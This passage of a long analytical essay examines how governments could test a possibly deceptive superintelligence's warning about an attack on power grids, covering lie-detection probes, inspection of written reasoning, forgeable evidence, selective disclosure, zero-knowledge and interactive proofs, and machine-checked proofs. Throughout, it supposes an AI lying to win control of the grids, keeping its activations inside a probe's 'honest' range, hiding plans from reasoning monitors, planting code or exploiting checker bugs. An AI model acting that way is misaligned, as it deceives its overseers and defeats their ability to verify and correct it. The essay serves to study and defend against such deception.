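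*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), a later study, had less success with identical denials using simpler detectors. It compared true and false instances of a model replying "I do not know the answer". Detectors built from role-played honest and deceptive characters responded mainly to the wording. Another detector, based on the difference between questions a model could answer and questions nobody could, distinguished the true replies from the false ones on two models out of four, and narrowly on a third. With thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of six detectors caught half the lies on any model. These detectors were much simpler than the best FIBS probe, so the two studies do not contradict each other, but they show that a good result from one kind of probe does not extend to all kinds.

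### Probing a superintelligence

Probes may work better on more capable models. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters and found that detectors generally caught more lies in the more capable ones. A model that represents the truth more clearly may also represent its own falsehoods more clearly. But this trend is for lies the models were instructed to tell. Spontaneous lies, tested in two models, were harder to catch in the larger one.

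Experiments on present models cannot rule out the possibility that a superintelligence would deliberately defeat the probe. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models to evade detection, though they consider doing so an important next step. A superintelligence might work out how the engineers had trained their probe and keep its activations within the range that the probe classifies as honest. It would have a strong reason to do so if the governments had announced that their decision depended on the probe's result.

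Smith and colleagues suggest that lies may have no common internal feature for a probe to find. Interrogators can exploit the stress that people often feel when they lie, but a person can lie without feeling it. A chess program may often play a particular kind of attack even though no part of it represents that attack, because it chooses each move through a separate search. A superintelligence might similarly choose each lie by calculating the consequences of what it said, without any internal sign common to all its lies.

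The system's concepts may also fail to match the question. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean for a system to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in its model of the world. If the system's closest concept to "attack" included harmless tests of the grid's defences, it could fully believe its warning when only a test was coming, and an accurate probe would classify it as honest.

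### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so engineers can inspect that too. One of Cooney and colleagues' models wrote that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing it, then told her it had no information about her gender. When another AI system read this kind of reasoning, it detected lies with a balanced accuracy of 82%, better than any of the probes in the study. The comparison favours this method, because the researchers had discarded cases in which the reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief.

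Written reasoning can also expose an honest mistake, which a lie detector cannot do. If the claimant wrote that an unfamiliar program was probably a weapon, an engineer might recognise it as the forgotten maintenance program. The reasoning would be most useful if the claimant did not expect anyone to read it, because a deceiver that expected readers could write innocent reasoning as easily as it could forge traffic records.

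Training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing even if nobody intends this. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention numerous incidents in which developers accidentally put training pressure on the written reasoning of leading models, for example by grading it. Smith and colleagues point out that a model whose rewards depend on its reasoning may learn to obscure it. If the developer had penalised the claimant for writing about deception, the claimant might have learned to keep its deceptive plans but stop writing them down. Anyone judging it by its written reasoning would then overestimate how much its behaviour had improved.

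Smith and colleagues think reading a model's reasoning works at present largely because current models struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. They describe several ways this could change. A more capable model might do more of its thinking between one word and the next, or write in a code that its readers do not notice. Developers might also build models that reason in numbers instead of words.

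A superintelligence could probably plan a lie without writing any of it down, so written reasoning that shows no sign of a lie would be weak evidence that it believed its warning. A passage in which it planned to invent an attack would be strong evidence that it did not. The engineers should therefore ask the developer for everything the system wrote in the weeks before the warning, and find out whether its training ever penalised it for what it wrote.

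## Demanding evidence, and evidence that is dangerous to show

Inspecting the claimant can at best show that it believes its warning. To learn whether an attack is coming, the governments need evidence about the grids and the attackers. They could demand this evidence from the claimant, but under the original assumptions, evidence that a deceiver could forge cannot raise the probability of an attack above about 16%. They should therefore find out who could have tampered with a piece of evidence before they consider how convincing it looks.

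### Who controls the evidence

The claimant has complete control over any data it supplies itself. It may have some control over instruments it could affect, such as a monitor on a network it can reach. It has the least control over observations that people make with tools, and at times and places, that it did not choose. The evidence in the grid case divides as follows:

| Evidence | Who controls it | Could a deceiver produce it if no attack were coming? |
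|---|---|---|
| Intercepted messages and a reconstruction of the attackers' plan | The claimant | Yes, by writing them |
| Traffic records that the claimant collected | The claimant | Yes, by inventing or altering entries |
| Live readings in a control room | The engineers, unless the claimant can reach the network | Yes, if it can get into the network |
| Harmful code in a working control unit | The engineers, unless the claimant has had access to the unit | Yes, by planting the code |
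| A flaw in a spare control unit from a locked store | The engineers | It could not fake the flaw, but it could point to a real one that nobody plans to exploit |
| Attackers' messages that an intelligence service obtained by itself | The intelligence service | Only by deceiving the service as well |

Even if engineers read the harmful code with their own reliable tools and understand every line, the claimant could have planted it. The engineers could compare the unit with a backup locked away before the claimant had any access to the grids. If the backup contains the same code, the claimant probably did not plant it.

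*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* provides a useful model for instruments that the claimant might affect. In one example, a central bank issues a report on the economy that is sometimes genuine and sometimes contains whatever the country's leader wants. A firm has to decide how much to invest without knowing which kind of report it is reading. Engineers are in the same position when they read a network monitor that a superintelligence might have altered.

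Suppose the monitor shows signs of an attack whenever a threat is real, and never when an honest claimant is mistaken. If a deceiver could always tamper with it, the 16% limit would apply. If the deceiver could do so only 1 time in 10, 50 of the 500 lies in the numerical example would remain, and the probability of a threat would be about 66%. If the deceiver could do so only 1 time in 100, the probability would be 95%.

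Protecting the monitor therefore helps more than taking more readings from it, since a deceiver that controls it can falsify a hundred readings as easily as one. Two monitors, each with a 1 in 10 chance of tampering, would also give 95%, but only if tampering with one did not make tampering with the other more likely. A superintelligence that could break into one could probably break into both. The engineers might do better to choose substations by rolling dice and inspect them in person, because the claimant could not know in advance which ones to prepare.

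### True evidence that the claimant selects

A claimant can also influence the governments without forging anything, by choosing what they look at. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and minds both kinds of error equally, so the judge will convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both initially put it at 30%. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to question and which laboratory tests to order, but has to report the result truthfully. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

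Imagine 100 such defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits all of them. An investigation that always found the truth would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. Each incriminated defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60.

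The prosecutor gets 60 convictions, half of them wrong, without lying or misleading the judge about the method. The judge decides 70 cases correctly, the same number as by acquitting everyone. The prosecutor cannot do better, because the judge's probabilities of guilt after the investigation must average 30% across the defendants. If 60 defendants are at 50%, the other 40 must be at zero.

The claimant would have similar power if it chose which tests the engineers ran. Given only its warning, the probability of a threat is 6%. If the governments would hand over control at 50%, the claimant could choose tests that won it control after about 12% of warnings, and half of those warnings would be false. The governments would be easier to steer if they were willing to act on a smaller probability. If they would act at 10% because the attack would be so destructive, the claimant could win control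 after about 60% of warnings, and nine in ten of those would be false.

These figures assume that the governments know how often each test gives a false result, as the judge does. A claimant that could hide these error rates might do even better. The engineers can protect themselves by deciding what to test before they hear the claimant's suggestions, and by asking for the results of every test it has run, including those that found nothing.

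### Evidence that the claimant does not show

The claimant might decline to show its evidence. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed sellers who can prove their products' quality but may choose not to. They found that a sceptical buyer should treat silence as a sign of the worst quality.

Suppose the claimant has a file that would justify putting the probability of an attack at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The governments initially think these five values are equally likely. The claimant wants their estimate of the probability to be as high as possible. It can show or withhold the file but cannot alter it.

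If the claimant always withheld the file, the governments would assume the average, 50%. A claimant with a 70% or 90% file would therefore show it. Once the governments expect this, they infer from silence that the file is 10%, 30% or 50%, which average 30%. A claimant with a 50% file now does better by showing it, so the governments infer that a silent claimant has a 10% or 30% file, an average of 20%. A claimant with a 30% file then shows it too, and the governments can conclude that a silent claimant has a 10% file. Economists call this unravelling.

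Unravelling requires evidence that nobody can fake. If the claimant could alter the file, it would always show the governments a 90% file, and they would learn nothing from it. The argument therefore applies to a flaw that engineers can test, but not to intercepted messages, which could be faked.

The governments must also know that the claimant has evidence it could show. It may have inferred the attack from thousands of faint signs, none of which would convince an engineer. Suppose that 80% of real threats came with unforgeable proof and that the claimant always showed it. Only 19 of the 95 true warnings would come without proof, along with all 1,490 false ones, so the lack of proof would reduce the probability of a real threat from 6% to 1.3%. If only 10% of real threats came with such proof, its absence would reduce the probability only to 5.4%.

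Another condition is that listeners know which way the claimant wants to move their beliefs. A claimant that feared a panic might hold back its most alarming evidence, so its silence could mean that the threat was worse than it had said. The listeners must also understand the evidence and become more sceptical when it is missing. Ministers who worried about being blamed for a blackout might instead give a claimant that withholds evidence the benefit of the doubt.

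Finally, the claimant must be able to show its evidence without doing harm. This condition may well fail in the grid case, because proof that an attack is possible could help somebody carry it out.

### When proof would help an attacker

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. To prove that the control unit has a flaw, the claimant would have to reveal the message that opens the circuit breakers. Engineers at many companies would need the message to test their own equipment, and an attacker who obtained it from any of them could cause a blackout. The proof could therefore make an attack possible even if nobody had been planning one.

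This danger gives an honest claimant a reason to withhold proof, and a deceiver can use it as an excuse for having none. Suppose again that 80% of real threats come with unforgeable proof, but that half of the time the proof is too dangerous to show. A warning presented without proof would then have a 3.7% chance of being true, compared with 1.3% if the claimant always showed what it had. The governments could not tell from the lack of proof alone whether the claimant was withholding it or had none.

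They could swear a small panel of experts to secrecy and let them examine everything. This would make the evidence safer to show but no harder to forge. The panel could study invented messages carefully and still believe them. The public would have to trust the experts' competence, honesty and discretion, and the judgment of whoever chose them. A superintelligence might also find it easier to persuade a few experts in private than a whole profession whose members could point out one another's mistakes.

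With partial disclosure, the claimant might say which model of control unit is faulty but keep the message secret. Engineers could then look for the flaw with their own tools, which would make the evidence much harder to forge, but attackers could look for it too. Until the engineers found the flaw, they would have to trust that the message existed and supported the warning.

Security researchers usually delay publication until the owners of a system have had time to repair it. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual delay for software at a few months, and longer for flaws that are hard to fix. The grid claimant could publish a hash of its evidence now, as it could for its forecasts, and the evidence itself after the repairs. The governments would still have to decide on its word alone. The risk of later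 exposure might deter a deceiver, unless it expected control of the grids to protect it from punishment.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can convince people that a statement is true without revealing why. Bischoff (2026), in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, explains that such a proof is possible for any statement with a proof people can verify. In an example from Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), a program adds two secret numbers and outputs 5. The proof shows that the program ran correctly without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

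In March 2026 Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, used this method to issue a real warning. Elliptic curve cryptography protects web traffic, electronic passports and cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin. The team had found a way for a future quantum computer to break one widely used form of it in about nine minutes, with roughly a tenth of the computing resources earlier designs required. They did not want to give attackers the design, but they recognised that an unsupported claim could also cause damage, since the value of a cryptocurrency depends on public confidence.

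Their proof concerned the most demanding part of the calculation, for which they had designed a secret circuit, a sequence of operations for a quantum computer. They wrote a program that ran the circuit on about 9,000 test inputs and stopped if the circuit got any wrong. The program derived the inputs from the circuit so that the team could not choose ones that a faulty circuit happened to get right. It also counted the operations and the qubits, a quantum computer's units of memory. Other software then produced a short proof that the program had finished successfully with some circuit of the stated size. Anyone could check this proof without seeing the circuit.

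In April the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better result than Google's. Google's most compact circuit used 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, which are among the most resource-intensive operations on a quantum computer. The forged proof listed 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's program did not check that the circuit's instructions were valid, and certain invalid ones made it perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. A second bug let the circuit erase information in a way that a quantum computer cannot.

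Google fixed the program, and its scientific result was unaffected. Before the fix, nobody could have distinguished the forgery from a real breakthrough by checking the proof. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers, proof systems and the people who understand them rather than in scientific experts. A superintelligence might find bugs in that software that no human reviewer would notice.

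The secret lasted about two months. André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, worked out a similar design from the Google team's earlier papers and published it. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Schrottenloher's most compact circuit needs 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates. His work gave outsiders much better evidence for Google's claim than the proof had, because they could examine his circuit directly.

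Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, concludes that his team at Google should have published openly. He argues that announcing a secret solution attracts more people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists can make it much easier to find. The announcement also tells criminals whom to threaten for the details. Partial disclosure has the same problems, since naming the faulty control unit would tell attackers where to look. But the governments in the grid case need secrecy for only thirty days, which is less time than Google kept its secret.

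The claimant could use the same method for the control unit. A program would simulate the unit, with the dangerous message as its secret input, and the proof would show that the claimant knew a message that opened the simulated breakers. As with any simulation or test, the engineers would still have to ask whether the simulation matched the real equipment and whether anybody planned to send the message.

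Cryptographic proofs could also establish where the warning came from. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way to prove that a particular model produced a particular response. The governments could use this to confirm that the warning came from the system whose record they had examined and that nobody had altered it on the way, but not that the warning was true.

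### The encryption warnings of 2026

In late 2026 the public heard two warnings about weaknesses in encryption that researchers had found with AI. Outsiders could check most of what mattered about one and very little about the other. The warnings came from companies and government agencies, and the AI systems involved were not superintelligent, but outsiders still had to judge claims about dangers they could not have discovered themselves.

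The first warning concerned post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Much of it depends on hard problems about lattices, regular arrangements of points in many dimensions. On 16 November Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers lattice results from unreleased Claude models. It published the results on 30 November, with proofs that a computer could check in Lean. The most prominent result was a quantum algorithm that attacks some problems about structured lattices, the type used in several American encryption standards.

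Anyone could run the software and confirm the theorem without trusting Anthropic or its models. The theorem did not settle whether the standards were in danger, and a panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group took up that question in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The structured lattices consist of *k* components of size *n*. When *k* is fixed, the attack's running time is about:

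*n*<sup>O(log *n*)</sup>

This grows much more slowly than an exponential as *n* increases, so very large lattices would be less secure than cryptographers had believed. But the two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep *n* at 256 and gain security by increasing *k*. The panel estimated that even their smallest versions would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations to break this way. Older attacks need far less computation, and even those are impractical.

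CIRG recommended that organisations continue adopting the standards, though it expected researchers to improve the attack. Ryan (2026) also concluded in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. The panel's members used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the resources it would need, so their check was not entirely independent of AI. They also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them, which would make it harder for a company to present only selected results.

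The second warning came on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. The agencies said the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On the same day, the NSA urged the owners and suppliers of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It described the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, as "a significant threat" (Alspach, 2026, *Why AI Could Threaten Encryption Before Quantum Computing*).

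The two descriptions are compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but they were easy to read as contradictory. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) points out that the NSA also named neither the companies nor the algorithms. Eight large technology companies, including Cloudflare, endorsed the NSA's advice within hours. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that the company had received a briefing. *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (TechSpot, 2026) quotes him as adding, "No, we can't give you all the details yet."

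The vague warning caused some of the harm that secrecy was supposed to prevent, because people guessed at what was being withheld. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes online fears that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency prices plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

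On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the source. They reported in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current encryption while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice results and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

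Outsiders still could not tell which systems were at risk, or whether the discoveries slightly weakened them or broke them completely. The NSA's guidance was only a weak clue. The agency told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken them. Matishak and Martin note that none of these methods were approved for national security systems anyway.

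Three agencies and eight companies agreed, but the agencies had learned of the weaknesses from the AI companies. The agencies' support adds a great deal if government cryptographers checked the mathematics themselves, but if they relied on what the companies told them, it adds little, like the agreement of the guru's disciples. The public statements don't make clear which happened. Two separate discoveries would also be good evidence against an honest mistake, but outsiders had only the companies' word that the discoveries were separate.

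The companies' plans are somewhat better evidence that they believed the warning. They had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in several years' time, but rescheduled the move for the first half of 2027, which would be an expensive way to support a claim they thought was false. Outsiders will be able to check part of this by testing which encryption the companies' public servers accept.

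The advice was also easier to follow than the grid claimant's request. The agencies asked organisations to adopt public standards that any cryptographer could examine, and adopting them would not give the AI companies control over anyone's systems. Organisations already needed to make this change because of quantum computers, so they could follow the advice without knowing whether the secret discoveries were real. The governments in the grid case have no other reason to give the claimant control, so their decision depends much more on whether its warning is true.

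## Testing a claim piece by piece

Even when a claimant supplies most of the evidence, humans can make it answer questions it did not choose. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true by answering the verifier's questions. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985 in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. The verifier chooses its questions partly at random, so it can reach the wrong verdict, but two guarantees limit how often. Soundness limits the chance that it accepts a false statement, and completeness guarantees a minimum chance that it accepts a true one from an honest prover. In the grid case, these guarantees would limit false acceptance and false rejection.

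Suppose an intelligence service has seized a diagram of a power network with code names for its substations. The engineers suspect that it shows an old training network and is harmless. The claimant replies that no way of matching the code names to the training network's substations makes the two diagrams agree. With 30 substations there are about 2.7 × 10<sup>32</sup> ways to match them, too many to try one by one. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, give a protocol that would let the engineers test the claim without trying any:

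1. An engineer secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two diagrams.
2. The engineer redraws it, giving the substations new names and positions at random.
3. The claimant sees only the new drawing and has to name the original.

If the networks differ, a sufficiently capable claimant can always answer correctly. If they are the same network, a redrawing of one looks exactly like a redrawing of the other, so the claimant can only guess which one was redrawn. A false claim has a 1 in 2<sup>20</sup> chance, or about one in a million, of surviving 20 rounds. Ordinary software could compare diagrams this small directly, but the same odds apply to networks of any size.

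### How far interactive proofs reach

Interactive proofs extend far beyond NP, the class of problems like factoring whose answers have short proofs. For instance, nobody knows of a short proof for every claim that two networks differ. IP is the class of problems whose answers a fast verifier can check by questioning a prover of unlimited power. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. Adi Shamir published a proof in 1992 that the two classes are the same, a result written as IP = PSPACE.

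For many board games with a limited number of moves, deciding whether the first player can force a win is a problem in PSPACE. A complete winning strategy has to cover every possible reply, so nobody could read one for a large game. By the theorem, a verifier could still confirm in a reasonable time that such a strategy exists.

Shamir's method turns the problem into a statement about polynomials, which are formulas such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1. To defend a false statement, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 10 or less agree at no more than 10 values of *x*. If the verifier picks *x* at random from a million values, the wrong polynomial has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving the right result. Otherwise, the prover has to defend a new false statement about that value, slightly simpler than the original. The prover and verifier repeat this until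 the remaining statement is simple enough for the verifier to calculate.

### The argument from a stronger deceiver

Many of the checks in earlier sections weaken as the claimant becomes more capable, but this does not prove that a sufficiently capable deceiver can defeat every check.

The coin toss shows that this is not true in general. Even a deceiver that had unlimited computing power and knew the engineers' whole procedure in advance would succeed in passing off identical networks as different only once in a million attempts. The redrawn diagram contains no information about how the coin landed, so greater intelligence would not help the deceiver guess the result.

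The guarantee depends on conditions that a superintelligence could attack. It might watch the coin through a hacked camera, or swap one of the diagrams halfway through. It might also exploit a bug in the program that redraws the diagrams, much as Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's proof program. The engineers still have better odds than they would trying to outwit the superintelligence, because hiding a coin toss is much easier than anticipating everything it might do.

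Some of the fastest protocols are sound only against provers with limited computing power, usually because they rely on cryptography that a stronger prover could break. AI systems found weaknesses in existing encryption in 2026, so the governments would have good reason to prefer protocols that do not assume the prover's computing power is limited.

Interactive proofs therefore answer the argument from a stronger deceiver for claims about mathematical objects, computations and fixed records that the verifier can consult. In the grid case, the verifier could use them to check whether a model network collapses without nine named substations, or whether a switching plan breaks any rule on a written list. The verifier can't use them to check whether the attackers intend to strike, because no calculation settles that.

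### A checker who makes mistakes

The classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check correctly. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a person who can misread a record or get tired. They describe each check with two numbers. The highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check is *q*. The lowest chance that the person executes the check correctly, whatever the claimant has said, is *c*. Catching a false claim requires both a correct execution and a check that exposes the fault, so the chance that a false claim passes is at most:

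1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The reviewer starts with a score of 1 and divides it by this false-pass bound after every pass. If there is a single failure, the reviewer rejects the claim and the review ends. The reviewer accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the chance of false acceptance they will tolerate. For a 1% chance, the threshold is 100.

The paper's first theorem is a soundness guarantee: the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most *δ*, however the claimant adapts its answers. The reasoning resembles a series of fair bets. If a false claim passes 80% of the time, the score rises from 1 to 1.25 when it passes and drops to 0 when it fails, so on average it stays at 1. A gambler who starts with one coin and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever holding 100 coins.

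The second theorem concerns completeness. If *a* is the chance that an honest claimant gives an adequate answer, and *K* passes are enough to reach the threshold, a true claim is accepted with probability at least (*ac*)<sup>*K*</sup>. The reviewers must have enough time and patience to complete *K* checks. The theorem also allows *a* and *c* to vary from round to round.

Suppose the claimant lists 750 control units that contain harmful code, and the grid would collapse if any 600 of them failed together. The list supports the warning unless more than 150 entries, or 20%, are wrong. The engineers repeatedly pick a unit from the list at random and inspect it, and they do this correctly 99.5% of the time. With a 1% limit on false acceptance:

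false-pass bound = 1 − 0.995 × 0.2 = 0.801

0.801<sup>21</sup> ≈ 0.0095

So 21 inspections are enough. If the claimant always answers adequately, a fully correct list passes all of them with a probability of at least 0.995<sup>21</sup>, or about 90%.

Suppose the claimant supplies a plan for isolating the grids with 1,000 switching instructions, any of which could cut off a hospital if wrong. The plan might be unsafe because of only one bad instruction. The table shows how quickly the work of checking grows as faults become rarer, assuming that any mistake by an engineer makes a true claim fail.

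| Share of bad parts in a false claim | Random checks needed | Chance that a true claim survives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21 | 90% |
| 5% | 91 | 63% |
| 1% | 461 | 10% |
| 0.1% (one in 1,000) | about 4,600 | 1 in 12 billion |

For the switching plan, reading all 1,000 instructions once would be better. An engineer would miss a single bad instruction only 0.5% of the time, but a correct plan would still pass less than 1% of the time. If three engineers checked each instruction and went with the majority, and their mistakes were independent, they would misjudge about one instruction in 13,400. A correct plan would then pass 93% of the time.

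A deceiver could try to write an instruction that all three engineers would misread in the same way, which would make their mistakes less independent. Zhang and colleagues require *c* to hold against every possible claimant, including one that gives accurate answers in a form that makes the check harder. An average success rate from trials with a cooperative system would not show that *c* meets this requirement. Zhang and colleagues have not tested their protocol on people, so the 99.5% in this example is an assumption.

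The engineers can spend a random half of their rounds on whatever looks suspicious and choose the other questions at random. If they assume in the calculation that the suspicion-led rounds catch nothing, they need 44 rounds instead of 21 for the list of control units to keep the chance of false acceptance at most 1%. A correct list then passes about 80% of the time. The extra rounds may be worthwhile if the engineers are good at spotting trouble.

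Splitting the work can also help when a single complete check is too demanding. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a person has to confirm the product of two large tables of numbers and may accept a false result at most 5% of the time. Multiplying the tables again would expose any error, but they assume the person would do this correctly only 94% of the time, so a false result could pass 6% of the time. A quicker check, which multiplies the tables by a random column of numbers and compares the results, exposes an error at least half the time. Five such checks reduce the chance of accepting a false result to about 3%, while a true result passes all five 91% of the time. The comparison depends on how much easier the small checks are, which the paper also assumes.

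A review with a known detection rate can provide much stronger evidence than material that could be forged. If a true claim passes 90% of the time and a false one at most 1%, the likelihood ratio for a pass is at least 90. If the governments could test the existence of the threat this way and the claim passed, the probability that the bare warning is true would rise from 6% to at least 85%, whether the false warnings were mistakes or lies. Inspecting the 21 control units would establish much less, because the claimant could have planted the code in all 750.

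Questioning without a known detection rate gives no such guarantee. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had AI models question one another, and they note that the formal guarantees do not carry over. Zhang and colleagues analyse results in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to graduate-level science questions. Haiku accepted without revision 67% of the answers that were initially right and 15% of those that were initially wrong. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio (the first rate divided by the second) fell from about 4.5 to 0.8, so acceptance was no longer evidence that an answer was right. One possible reason is that Haiku challenged only the claims it partly understood. Engineers who asked a superintelligence whatever questions occurred to them could have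 the same problem.

### Facts outside the proof

Shamir's method needs the whole problem in mathematical form, because the verifier has to calculate the last step. A claim about the grids also depends on facts that nobody can calculate, such as whether a particular unit contains harmful code. Theorists represent such facts with an oracle, a source of answers whose workings are hidden. IP = PSPACE does not always hold when the problem involves consulting an oracle.

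The difficulty is clearest when a claim depends on every fact at once. Suppose the claimant says that an odd number of 1,000 circuit breakers are open. If it misreports a single breaker, its conclusion is wrong. Engineers who inspect 100 breakers at random have a 90% chance of missing the one it misreported. Cross-examining the claimant doesn't help, because it can answer exactly as an honest system would if that breaker were in the other position.

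Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider an oracle whose answers are random, so that knowing some of them does not help predict the others. They show that there are computations of every length whose results a verifier cannot check with far fewer questions to the oracle than the whole computation might need. This remains true if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds, and even if the prover has limited power.

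The theorem rules out a general shortcut, but not every claim about the world has to be this hard to check. Barbara and colleagues' argument requires only that some computations be hard, and real facts usually have more of a pattern than random answers. For example, if engineers know that a factory installed the same software in every unit of a batch, they can learn something about the rest by inspecting one.

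The next section discusses one response, which is to add a second AI system that argues against the first. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) instead keeps a single prover and restricts the claims. The paper calls a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Computing whether the number of breakers is odd is as far from robust as possible, while the list of 750 units can tolerate 150 errors.

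In their protocol, the prover first commits to a list of the facts its conclusion uses by sending a checksum, a short code computed from the full list. An interactive proof then shows that the conclusion follows from the list, or from one very close to it. The verifier picks entries at random and looks them up for itself. If nearly all the entries are right, correcting the others would not change a robust conclusion. If many are wrong, the random lookups will probably find one.

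The number of lookups depends mainly on the fraction of errors the conclusion can tolerate, and hardly at all on the length of the list. The number also rises when some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones, because the prover could otherwise choose convenient questions later in the chain. One version of the protocol is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power. Chen and colleagues also have a version that needs only one lookup when the outside facts follow a simple algebraic pattern, but it is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

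Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural to require when the facts are human judgments, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that changes with one judgment is not worth much. This argument is less convincing for facts about the grid, where a conclusion that depends on one saboteur in one control room may be fragile but correct.

### Which threat claims are robust

A claim that a danger is already widespread can often be robust. If the claimant warns that thousands of people in many cities carry a new virus, public health officials can test a random sample, and a few mistaken entries will not matter. But a warning that one laboratory is about to release the virus depends on a few facts about that laboratory. In the grid case, the harmful code in 750 units is like the widespread virus, and the order to activate it is like the planned release.

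A claim can depend on a single fact without being hard to check if it points to something people can inspect, such as the faulty control unit. The difficult claims are those that require many facts to be right at once, or that a single exception would make false, such as "nothing already in place will stop it". A forecast date is also difficult because the engineers have nothing to look up.

A claim about the attackers' intentions could in principle be robust, resting on hundreds of small signs, such as purchases, training sessions and journeys, none of them essential. Random checks would then expose a claimant that had invented many of the signs. But they would not expose a bluff by the attackers, because the staged purchases and journeys would be real, and the claimant's mistake would be in what it inferred from them.

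The facts must also stay fixed while people check them, so the engineers would have to disconnect the control units first or keep their choices secret until they arrive.

The governments can sometimes ask for a more robust version of a claim, in which isolated errors matter less. For example, they could reject a switching plan in which every instruction is critical and ask for one that gives each hospital two independent supplies. Such a plan might take longer to carry out, which is a serious drawback with thirty days left.

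### What a machine-checked proof certifies

A proof in a formal language like Lean removes the need for sampling, because a computer can check every step. Freer and Subramanian's *Lean* (2026) describes the design as a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks proofs from sources nobody has to trust, so the source can be an AI system. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and wrote its results in Lean. The post says it "hardly caused a stir" when Anthropic put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean the week before.

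Anthropic's code for Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines. The company asked the Xena blog's author to examine it, but the author's computer ran out of memory trying to check it, and the author had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. The proof was too long for any person to read carefully enough to vouch for it, but a machine could verify it, provided that the kernel had no bugs and the code stated the right theorem.

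In July 2026 Lean's official kernel had a bug. Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was produced with AI assistance, and it passed both the kernel and a separate checker called nanoda. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report, and nanoda's bug had been fixed a week before the report.

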